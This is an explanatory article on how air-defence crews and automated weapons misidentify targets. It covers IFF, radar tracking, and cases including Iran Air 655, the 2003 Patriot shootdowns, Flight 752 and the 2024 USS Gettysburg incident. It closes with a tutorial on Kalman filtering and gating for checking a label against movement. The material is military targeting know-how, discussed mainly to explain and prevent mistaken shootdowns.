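# Mistaken identity in autonomous targeting, and checking a target's claimed identity against its movement

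## What does it mean to identify a target, and how can the answer be wrong?

Target identification means deciding what an object is, whose it is, and whether a military force may attack it. Soldiers once did most of this by eye, but aircraft and missiles now move too fast and too far away for that, so air-defence crews depend on radar, radio codes and software. Some weapons can identify a target and fire with little or no human help. Crews and systems have mistaken an airliner for a fighter, a friendly jet for a missile, and a civilian car for a military one. One safeguard is to compare an object's supposed identity with how it moves and what other sensors report, and to hold fire while these disagree.

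### From an echo to a decision to fire

Suppose a warship's radar sends out a pulse and an echo returns 400 microseconds later. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the pulse has covered 120 kilometres there and back, and whatever reflected it is 60 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. This is a detection, but it doesn't establish that the radar has found a ship or aircraft, since a flock of birds or a patch of rough sea can also return an echo.

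Four seconds later the antenna comes round again and picks up an echo at 59.2 kilometres. If both echoes came from one object, that object is closing at 200 metres per second, or 720 kilometres an hour. Two readings give a poor estimate of speed, because an error of 100 metres in each could shift it by as much as 50 metres per second. The software therefore keeps adding new readings to form a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. But the echoes in a track may not all come from the same object. The software must assign each new echo to a track, and it can choose the wrong one when two aircraft fly close together.

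The next step is classification, which means deciding what type of object the track is. At 200 metres per second, the contact is too fast to be a ship or a helicopter, but it could be an airliner, a fighter or a cruise missile. Its height, path and echo strength narrow the choice. Identification then settles whose object it is and whether the force may attack it. Even a perfect classification may not answer those questions. For example, Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27 fighter. The crew sees the outcome as a label on a screen, such as "friend", "hostile" or "unknown". The last step is engagement, which means firing. At its present speed, the contact will be overhead in five minutes, and the ship would have to fire well before then.

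Each step uses the result of the previous one as if it were certain, so someone who reads "hostile" beside a symbol may not see that there was earlier doubt about which echo belonged to which track.

### Where the label comes from

The most direct way to learn whose aircraft is approaching is to query it by radio, using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ship transmits a coded question, and a radio set aboard the aircraft, called a transponder, replies automatically. The delay and direction of the reply give a position, which the software uses to assign the reply to a radar track. Each type of question is called a "mode", and civil and military aircraft share some modes.

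| Mode | Who uses it | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A two-digit code for the type of mission |
| 2 | Military | A four-digit code for a particular aircraft or unit |
| 3/A | Military and civil | A four-digit code, usually from air traffic control |
| C | Military and civil | The aircraft's altitude, from its own pressure sensor |
| 4 and its successor, 5 | Military | An encrypted reply that confirms a friend |
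| S | Chiefly civil | A unique 24-bit aircraft address, with altitude and other data |

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that a target is friendly. A reply in a mode shared by military and civil aircraft is much weaker evidence. Mode 3/A codes have four digits, each from 0 to 7, which allows only 4,096 codes, so controllers must reuse them. Military aircraft also reply in this mode, so a reply does not prove that an aircraft is civil.

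A missing reply to an IFF challenge is even weaker evidence, because IFF can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong cryptographic key, and airliners carry no equipment for the encrypted modes, 4 and 5. If 98 airliners and two enemy aircraft crossed an area in a day, all 100 would fail the encrypted challenge, and a crew that treated failure as proof of hostility would be wrong 98 times.

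Crews and software therefore draw on other sources. Radar gives speed, height and path. A receiver can pick up the contact's own transmissions, and the frequency and rhythm of an aircraft's radar often indicate the radar model, though manufacturers sell the same model to several countries. A camera can show shape and markings if distance and cloud allow. Flight plans list the airliners that should be in the area if they are on time and on route. Data links, the networks over which ships, aircraft and ground units share tracks, can provide another unit's better view, but they can also pass on that unit's mistakes. Most of these sources help identify the contact's type, but far fewer help identify its owner, which the crew often has to infer.

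### Who acts on the label

A wrong label causes harm when a person or a machine attacks because of it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with no further human action. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. A decision-support system is software that informs the people who decide, for example by filtering reports, forecasting an enemy's movements or proposing targets. Armed forces can use it from early planning through to the assessment of an attack, whereas an autonomous weapon is used only to carry the attack out.

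An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. But that person may not catch the mistake. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system's output over their own critical judgement.

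Some weapons can operate on either side of this line. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires. The US research organisation CNA (Center for Naval Analyses, 2018) describes a 2003 case in which a Patriot system in Iraq classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later.

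Most documented shootdowns involved automated systems with people in charge, so they are indirect evidence about full autonomy. Some of the errors, such as a wrong classification or a friendly report that is never matched to the right track, arise before anyone makes a decision and could arise just as easily in a weapon without a crew. The crew's own part in these shootdowns is a poor guide to autonomous weapons, which would not panic but would also have no operator to notice that something on the screen looked odd.

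### Misidentification and collateral damage

CNA's research on civilian harm grew out of its research on friendly fire. By its count, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in the high-intensity fighting in Iraq in 2003. In one of those incidents, its analysts found that a pilot had linked information about a threat to the wrong location, where there were friendly troops and civilians. The analysts had reconstructed the friendly fire incidents in detail from investigation reports and operational records. They later applied the same method to civilian casualties, and have since analysed about 2,000 incidents from several conflicts.

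*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) derives two main causes of accidental harm to civilians from this work. In collateral damage, a force attacks a valid military target and hurts civilians nearby. Sometimes the attackers foresaw this and judged it proportionate. More often, in the incidents CNA reviewed, they did not know that civilians were there, or the weapon missed, or it set off a second explosion. In misidentification, the attackers target civilians they believe to be the enemy. A more accurate weapon reduces collateral damage but not the harm from misidentification, because the force is aiming at the civilians.

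One kind of misidentification is misperception, in which something about civilians' appearance or behaviour makes them look like a threat. CNA gives an example from Kunar province, Afghanistan, in May 2011. After a week of daily attacks, soldiers at an observation post saw figures on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. One of them apparently had a weapon slung over the back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were girls between 6 and 17, cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

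Words can influence perception in the same way. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a partly declassified US military study, Sarah Sewall of Harvard, Larry Lewis of CNA and their colleagues warned about "leading language", such as the term "military-age male" or the habit of describing anyone who digs as planting a bomb. When such a phrase is passed up to the commander, the commander hears a guess stated as a description.

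In misassociation, the information is correct but someone attaches it to the wrong object. Lewis gives an example in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. In 2010, US special forces in Afghanistan knew that enemy fighters were somewhere along a certain bearing. They searched along it with a drone and followed the nearest thing on that line, three vehicles that turned out to be civilian.

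The details match a strike in Uruzgan province that February, which CNA describes more fully. The drone crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the US troops they were supposedly about to attack. Imagery analysts had told the crew that children were present, but the troops who had to decide on the strike never learned of it. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing 23 civilians and wounding 12 by the count in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*. If Lewis's account is of this strike, the vehicles seem to have been wrongly labelled because of a misassociation, and misperception then kept the label in place for hours.

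### "About half" of the casualties in Afghanistan

US forces in Afghanistan at first assumed that civilian deaths were collateral damage, and their measures to reduce those deaths failed between 2006 and 2008. CNA's analysts attributed the failure to this assumption and found that about half the civilian harm came from misidentification.

The two CNA accounts word the finding differently. Lewis and Ilachinski say that misidentification was at work "about half the time" in the incidents, while CNA attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties to it. These shares can differ. If five misidentifications hurt one person each and five cases of collateral damage hurt six people each, misidentification accounts for half the incidents but only a seventh of the casualties. Both statements can be true only if the two kinds of incident hurt about the same number of people on average. In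 Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff paper that shares its main title with the 2010 study, Lewis went a little further and called misidentification "the primary cause", citing that study. Lewis was also the lead analyst of the 2010 study, so the agreement between these accounts doesn't independently confirm the finding.

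The records behind the figure are thin for much of the war. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, and according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, reliable numbers exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the conflict. The tracking cell recorded the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of casualties for each incident in a spreadsheet. Where it could, CNA combined such operational records with open sources and information from civil society groups. The 2010 team, which also interviewed troops in the field, found that the cell had only a handful of staff, could not confirm or clarify reports, and received data of uneven type and quality. The team described its own material as ranging "from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent".

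The share might also be too low. If nobody discovers afterwards that the dead were civilians, a misidentification is recorded as a successful attack on the enemy. Collateral damage can go unnoticed too, but in those cases the attackers have less reason to be sure that everyone they hit was a fighter. Nobody can tell from the records how large this effect was.

"About half" is best read as a rough estimate for one war, which shows that misidentification was not rare there. It should not be applied to air defence, because the Afghan cases mostly involved people and vehicles on the ground and an enemy without uniforms. CNA lists air defence among the settings where civilians are either rarely present or easy to recognise. That is true in many places but not everywhere, since air defences have shot down airliners.

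CNA also uses the figure to argue that having a person pull the trigger will not by itself protect civilians, and the cases support this. But they cannot show whether a machine would do better. That would require comparing the rate of mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons with the rate for comparable weapons under human control, and CNA recommends that states make this comparison.

### Comparing the label with the movement

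In the warship example, an officer who expects an attack might report the approaching contact as a fighter diving towards the ship, and that label would go onto its track. If the radar's height readings, taken ten seconds apart, are 3,000, 3,120 and 3,240 metres, the contact is actually climbing at 12 metres per second.

Comparing those readings with the label is a kinematic check, which tests whether an object's measured speed, height, climb, turn and path fit what someone has said it is. Here they do not fit, which shows that the part of the label that made firing seem urgent is false. The readings cannot prove that the contact is an airliner, because fighters climb too. The sensible response is a hold, a stop on engagement until the crew has found out why the report and the measurements disagree.

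A target's claimed identity can be checked against its movement without radar, and the target need not be an aircraft. In Uruzgan, vehicles thought to be closing in for an attack spent part of the morning driving away instead, and the drone's video showed this. In Kunar the same check would have helped little, because from a distance a girl bending to cut grass moves much like a man digging in.

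## What went wrong in the best-documented mistaken shootdowns?

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the crew took for a fighter diving at the ship. The ship's radar had measured the aircraft climbing all the way. Checking that identification against the radar track would have exposed the conflict, but nobody did so in time. Movement was less helpful in some later shootdowns. In 2003 a British jet's descent led a computer to class it as a missile. In 2020, by Iran's account, a missile crew shot down an airliner because their radar was measuring its direction wrongly.

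### Iran Air Flight 655

The airliner, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, for a short flight to Dubai. Iran's air force and airlines shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. When the airliner took off, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz for four minutes. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. The radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres). About seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

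Aegis recorded the radar's measurements and which buttons many of the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the tapes with the crew's memories. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the F-14 label to a stray IFF reply.

The identification supervisor had selected the new track as it left the airport and was watching for replies. His equipment displayed only replies from a chosen distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still displaying replies from the airfield's distance as the airliner flew out to sea. It picked up a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground,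 because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the main screen.

This was a misassociation, a real reply attached to the wrong aircraft. From takeoff to impact, the main Aegis computer, which ties each reply to a track, recorded only Mode 3 from the airliner, with the code 6760, and never Mode 2. One of the supervisor's colleagues challenged the aircraft again and also got only Mode 3, but he still believed it was an F-14. The Mode 3 reply did not rule that out, since US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every mode and sometimes follow civil air routes.

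Speed did not distinguish the Airbus from an F-14 either. The tapes show the aircraft accelerating from 232 knots (nautical miles per hour) to 385. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and US forces had seen Iranian F-14s patrol at 350 to 400. However, the aircraft was climbing, which contradicted the crew's belief that it was diving at them.

That belief took hold in the last minute or two. A petty officer who kept the others informed about aircraft began calling out that this one was speeding up and descending 1,000 feet per mile. At about six miles a minute, that would have been 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was actually climbing at about 1,800 feet a minute, and no ordinary radar error would explain so large a difference. Several other crew members also remembered a descent.

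| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height on the ship's tapes (feet) | Heights that crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000; 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700; 11,000 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 7,800; 10,000 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

An operator could read the correct height by selecting the track and looking at a small text display on his console. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed each track's position and label but not its height. Rogers had selected the gunboats, and he did not normally use the text display because he thought his operators read it better than he did. His chief adviser on air defence had a display directly in front of him that would have shown the climb, but he passed on the shouted reports without checking the display because he trusted the people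 making them.

The investigators never fully explained those reports. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit what they expect. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that someone mistook distances for heights. The petty officer may have been reading out distances, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and his listeners may have misunderstood, or he may have confused the two figures himself.

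### Would the correct height have stopped the shot?

In their comments on the investigation, senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

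Crowe's point is reasonable, but Rogers had already held fire once. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, then waited when the aircraft reached that range because the ship had detected no radar signals from it to support identifying it as an F-14. He might have waited again if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense investigation, wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

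Rogers had other grounds for suspicion, but they were weaker than they seemed at the time. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but its pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the emergency frequency. Some warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian F-14" or "Iranian fighter". The aircraft was 3.4 miles off the centre line of its airway, which extended ten miles to either side.

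The ship also had a timetable of civil flights. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, a sailor checked it and reported no matching flight. Cox blames this partly on the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

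Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a highly critical article, argues that he brought some of this time pressure on himself by racing towards the gunboats for half an hour and entering Iranian territorial waters. Rogers denied entering them, but Crowe later acknowledged that the ship had. On this view, the mistake began before anyone misread a display. Cox notes that Iran still regards the shootdown as deliberate.

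### What USS Sides saw

The frigate USS Sides, which had less advanced equipment than the Vincennes, was about 18 miles away from it and tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat. He told the U.S. Naval Institute in 1992 that he had explained this to a puzzled officer by saying, "He's climbing. He's slow." If his account is accurate, he based his correct judgment on the aircraft's movement.

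The earlier record is slightly less clear. According to the US Department of Defense report, Carlson noted a height of 11,000 feet, but the report does not list the climb among the reasons for his judgement. The reasons it lists are how near the aircraft would pass to his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and the lack of any precedent. Carlson was also in an easier position than Rogers, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

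He did not tell the Vincennes what he thought, because he assumed an Aegis cruiser had better information. Meanwhile, some of his own crew had recognised the transponder code as that of a civil flight carrying pilgrims. They recalled reporting this to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it.

### The question about track 4474

Ships that share tracks over a data link give each track a number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides reported it as 4131. When the Aegis computer matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, it kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. Another US ship then gave 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers later said that he had asked at the critical moment what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the number and answered that it was descending fast, which was true of the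 A-6.

The US Department of Defense investigation concluded that track numbers had not been mixed up. But its evidence is that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which does not rule out the reuse of 4474. The ship's tapes also show that when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, an operator at a weapons console selected the other aircraft, track 4474, for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles from the ship, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

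In a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the 4474 reading with the others on the tapes. The airliner's height rose almost exactly in step as its distance fell, with a correlation of −0.997, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Adding the 4474 reading weakened the correlation to −0.293. This confirms that the reading came from a different aircraft, although its distance already made that fairly obvious. It does not show that anyone passed the reading to the captain.

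The crew's memories are better evidence. Two operators recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, far above anything the airliner reached but very close to the A-6's speed. Another recalled a height of 12,000 feet at 25 miles, when the airliner was at 8,400 feet and the A-6 at about 11,900. But several people also recalled 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea, so some of the memories may come from after the shot. One five-second reading cannot show whether an aircraft is descending, so the claim of a descent rests mainly on what Rogers said.

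One objection, in the U.S. Naval Institute article, is that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the airliner came within 20 miles, and so before track 4474 reappeared. The mix-up could not have caused that first decision, but it could have influenced his second, about two minutes later, when he fired. Cox presents the mix-up as fact, but it is safer to call it probable.

Rogers had a label that needed checking, and asking about the target's movement was sensible. But if the answer described a different aircraft whose movement happened to fit the label, asking made things worse.

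### Two jets and the Patriot system, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes had to compare the label with the movement themselves. The Patriot air-defence system makes a similar comparison automatically, matching each track's flight profile and other characteristics against stored threat criteria. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook two friendly jets for missiles and shot them down.

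Their main task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

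A British board of inquiry listed the classification criteria first among the contributory factors (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them once it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

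The criteria also included the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 had passed a check on the ground, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew could not follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF because they did not know theirs had failed.

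All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is not encrypted, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that this might explain the missing codes. Having only this radio link also left the crew without a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

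The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but having them would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1. If a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, both modes would have failed together. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong at once.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The Tornado's first few seconds of movement had caused the mistake, but the board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This is a good argument for a hold, although waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile.

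US Central Command, which ran the war, instead emphasized the failed transponder, saying it had led the system to misidentify the jet, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It also found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed on both points but listed seven other factors, including the rules themselves. A broken transponder is an ordinary fault, but it proved fatal here because the criteria were broad enough that a descending jet sending no transponder signal could meet them.

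The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The jet and another F/A-18 were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which then marked the jet's path as a missile track, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database on Central Command's findings. A second battery made the same mistake. According to CNA's description of this case, the operator did not examine the track before the system fired.

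Two batteries and a command centre all reported a missile, but their agreement was weak evidence. The centre had acted on a battery's report, and the batteries used the same kind of equipment, so one flaw in that equipment could have misled all three.

It is much less clear why the F/A-18 was mistaken for a ballistic missile than why the Tornado was misidentified. A ballistic missile normally falls much faster and more steeply than an F/A-18 flies, so an accurate track of the jet should not have fitted that label. But the computer's track may have been inaccurate. In a broadcast quoted in another AI Incident Database entry, a reporter travelling with a Patriot unit described crews seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Some of these targets did not exist. If the system had attached a false track to the F/A-18, the measurement was as much at fault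 as the criteria. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

The board was more confident about the general weaknesses. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems could not reliably share tracks or recognise when two of them were following the same object. Patriot ran largely automatically because it was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the batteries engaged.

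US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the main phase of the war, and two of those (18 percent) were friendly jets, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). The risk to any one flight was very small, but with about 41,000 flights and 60 batteries, even a very rare error had many chances to happen.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that covers both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, looks for their origins in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. Both cases offer good evidence for this, because the relevant design decisions were made long before the crews went on duty. The large screens on the Vincennes were designed without altitude readings, and the Patriot was given one broad set of criteria for identifying missiles anywhere in the world.

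### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a Boeing 737 left Tehran for Kyiv with 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. Minutes after takeoff, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing everyone on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting to shooting it down. A Guards commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile.

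Iran's investigators blamed the shootdown on a misaligned mobile missile launcher. They said its crew had moved it and not realigned it with north afterwards. The launcher's own radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to calculate the target's compass direction. An Iranian report in 2020 put the error at 107 degrees, and the final report, in March 2021, put it at 105.

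An aircraft flying north-west has a compass heading of 315 degrees. Adding the 105-degree error gives 420, which is the same as 60 degrees, or roughly east-north-east. Iran said this made an airliner leaving the airport appear to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission.

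The misalignment would explain why the airliner seemed to be coming from a threatening direction. But it would only have rotated the radar picture around the launcher, leaving each target's distance, speed, height and rate of climb unchanged. The operator should still have seen the object climbing steadily, which did not fit its identification as a cruise missile, since cruise missiles usually fly low and level.

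The airliner also had a working transponder and clearance from civil controllers. Several other airliners had left the same airport that morning. If any of them came within the radar's range after the crew had moved the launcher, it too would have appeared in the wrong place, and comparing that position with its known route would have revealed the error.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens, did not accept Iran's report as an adequate explanation. Canada's Transportation Safety Board thought misidentification was plausible, but said Iran had offered little evidence for it and had not explained the underlying causes. The Canadian government also objected that Iran was in effect investigating itself, since the facts about the launcher came from the military that had fired it.

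In a separate report in June 2021, a Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, and thought the operator had probably acted on his own. But it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions that made the shootdown possible, including their decision to leave the airspace open to airliners while missile crews were on high alert.

The misalignment is physically possible and would explain the apparent approach towards Tehran, but outside investigators have not been able to confirm it. It is therefore less certain than the climb of Flight 655, which is recorded on surviving tapes from the Vincennes.

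### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and missiles at ships in the area. Two of the carrier's F/A-18s were returning to the carrier when the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired. One missile shot down the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed the second jet.

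The US Navy released its investigation in December 2025. A jet returning to its carrier flies towards the ships and loses height, much as an attacking missile might, so its movement could support the wrong label. Speed might have helped the crew tell them apart, because a jet slows down to land and a cruise missile does not. How much it could have helped depends on how far away the jets were when the crew had to decide.

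The investigators found faults in both the IFF and the data link, the two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly. The watch team did not know about the IFF fault, so they did not know they could disregard the lack of a reply, and it looked like a sign that the targets were hostile. It had looked the same to the Patriot crew in 2003, who also had no warning that a fault might be the cause.

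### The losses of 2026

Friendly fire has brought down four more US jets during the war with Iran. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Toropin (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15E fighters in March 2026. That does not establish what the Kuwaiti crews thought they were firing at or what their equipment showed.

On 4 December 2026 an F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and US forces in the area. An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton wrote that it was unclear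 whether anything had hit it directly. The full investigation was still under way on 6 December.

The Pentagon said the same day that it would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new phrase doesn't specify how the mistake happened. The other pilot may have misidentified the F-16, or there may have been no identification error because the pilot fired at a real drone and the missile then homed in on the F-16 instead.

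### Three patterns

How much a check of the target's movement could have helped varied from case to case. When the movement contradicted the label, as Flight 655's climb did in 1988, someone only had to look at the right figure. When the movement suggested the wrong label, the check would have supported the mistake, and the crew needed narrower criteria, more time or better evidence from another source. When the system measured the movement wrongly or took it from another aircraft, the crew first had to find out whether the data were right. Flight 655 appears twice below because the probable mix-up over track 4474 was a separate error.

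| Pattern | Case | Label | What the movement showed | Why nobody caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement contradicted the label | Iran Air 655, 1988 | F-14 diving to attack | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | The large screens did not show height, and the captain's adviser did not check his own display |
| Movement suggested the wrong label | Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | A descent that met very broad criteria | The jet's IFF had failed without warning, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes and a wider air picture |
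| Movement suggested the wrong label (cause uncertain) | F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | A path that the system treated as a missile track, possibly because of false radar data | Two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake, and the operator did not examine the track |
| Movement suggested the wrong label | F/A-18s near USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Jets flying towards the ships to land | IFF and the data link were faulty, and the watch did not know about the IFF fault |
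| Movement measured wrongly (Iran's account) | Flight 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | A direction wrong by 105 to 107 degrees, though the climb was still measurable | The crew had not realigned the radar, and the operator fired without reaching his command centre |
| Movement attributed wrongly (probable) | Iran Air 655, track 4474 | F-14 diving to attack | The height and speed of a Navy jet 110 miles away | The computer had changed the airliner's track number without an alert |
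| Not yet known | Three F-15Es and an F-16, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

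## How can a system test whether a label fits the way an object moves?

A label such as "airliner" or "hostile missile" implies how an object should move. Software can turn that expected motion into a numerical prediction and compare it with the radar's measurements. On the Vincennes, anyone who looked at the right display could have seen that the supposed fighter, thought to be diving, was climbing. Most conflicts are less obvious because measurements contain errors and one type of aircraft can fly in many ways. The software therefore needs a rule for how large a difference matters.

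### Predicting the next reading

Tracking software uses a tracking filter, which predicts the next radar reading and corrects its prediction when the reading arrives. Without the filter, aircraft would appear to zigzag, because every reading is slightly wrong. *Improved NN-JPDAF for Joint Multiple Target Tracking and Feature Extraction* (Zheng and Wang, 2017) sets out the steps for the most common type, the Kalman filter.

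The contact approaching a warship in the earlier example was last seen at 59.2 kilometres, closing at 200 metres per second, so four seconds later it should be at 58.4 kilometres. The filter estimates how far off this prediction may be, since the speed estimate is rough and the pilot may have turned. The prediction's typical error might be 200 metres. The new reading puts the contact at 58.5 kilometres, with a typical error of 100 metres.

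The filter weights the prediction and the reading according to their variances, the squares of their typical errors, which are 40,000 for the prediction and 10,000 for the reading. It moves the estimate 40,000/50,000, or 80 percent, of the way from the prediction to the reading, which gives 58.48 kilometres. The new estimate has a typical error of about 90 metres, smaller than that of either figure alone. The filter also lowers its estimate of the closing speed a little, because the contact has not come as far as predicted, and then makes the next prediction.

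Before correcting a track, the software checks whether the reading belongs to it by accepting only readings within a set distance of the prediction, a test called gating. Here the gap between reading and prediction is 100 metres. The variance of such gaps is the sum of the variances of the reading and the prediction, 50,000, so a typical gap is about 224 metres and this one is not unusual. A gate that admits 99 percent of genuine readings would extend about 580 metres either side of the prediction. *Multi-sensor Multi-target Tracking with Robust kinematic data based Credal Classification* (Hachour, Delmotte and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation of ship tracking in which a reading too far from every known track could start a new one.

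When several tracks and readings lie close together, Zheng and Wang's method calculates a probability for each possible pairing. It accepts the most probable pair, removes that track and reading from the list, and repeats. If no reading fits a track, the filter carries its prediction forward uncorrected. Each missed reading increases the uncertainty and widens the gate.

### Scaling the gap by its uncertainty

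A gap of 100 metres means little if the typical gap is 224 metres and a great deal if it is 10. Engineers therefore divide the square of the gap by its variance. The general formula, which can handle several measurements at once, is

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − ẑ)

Here z is the list of measured values and ẑ is the list of predicted values. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how large the gaps between them usually are and how those gaps tend to vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by the variance. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so the multiplication works.

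Gating tests whether a new reading came from the same object as earlier ones by comparing it with ẑ, the reading predicted from the track's own past. A kinematic check calculates ẑ from the label instead, to test whether the object moves like the type it is supposed to be.

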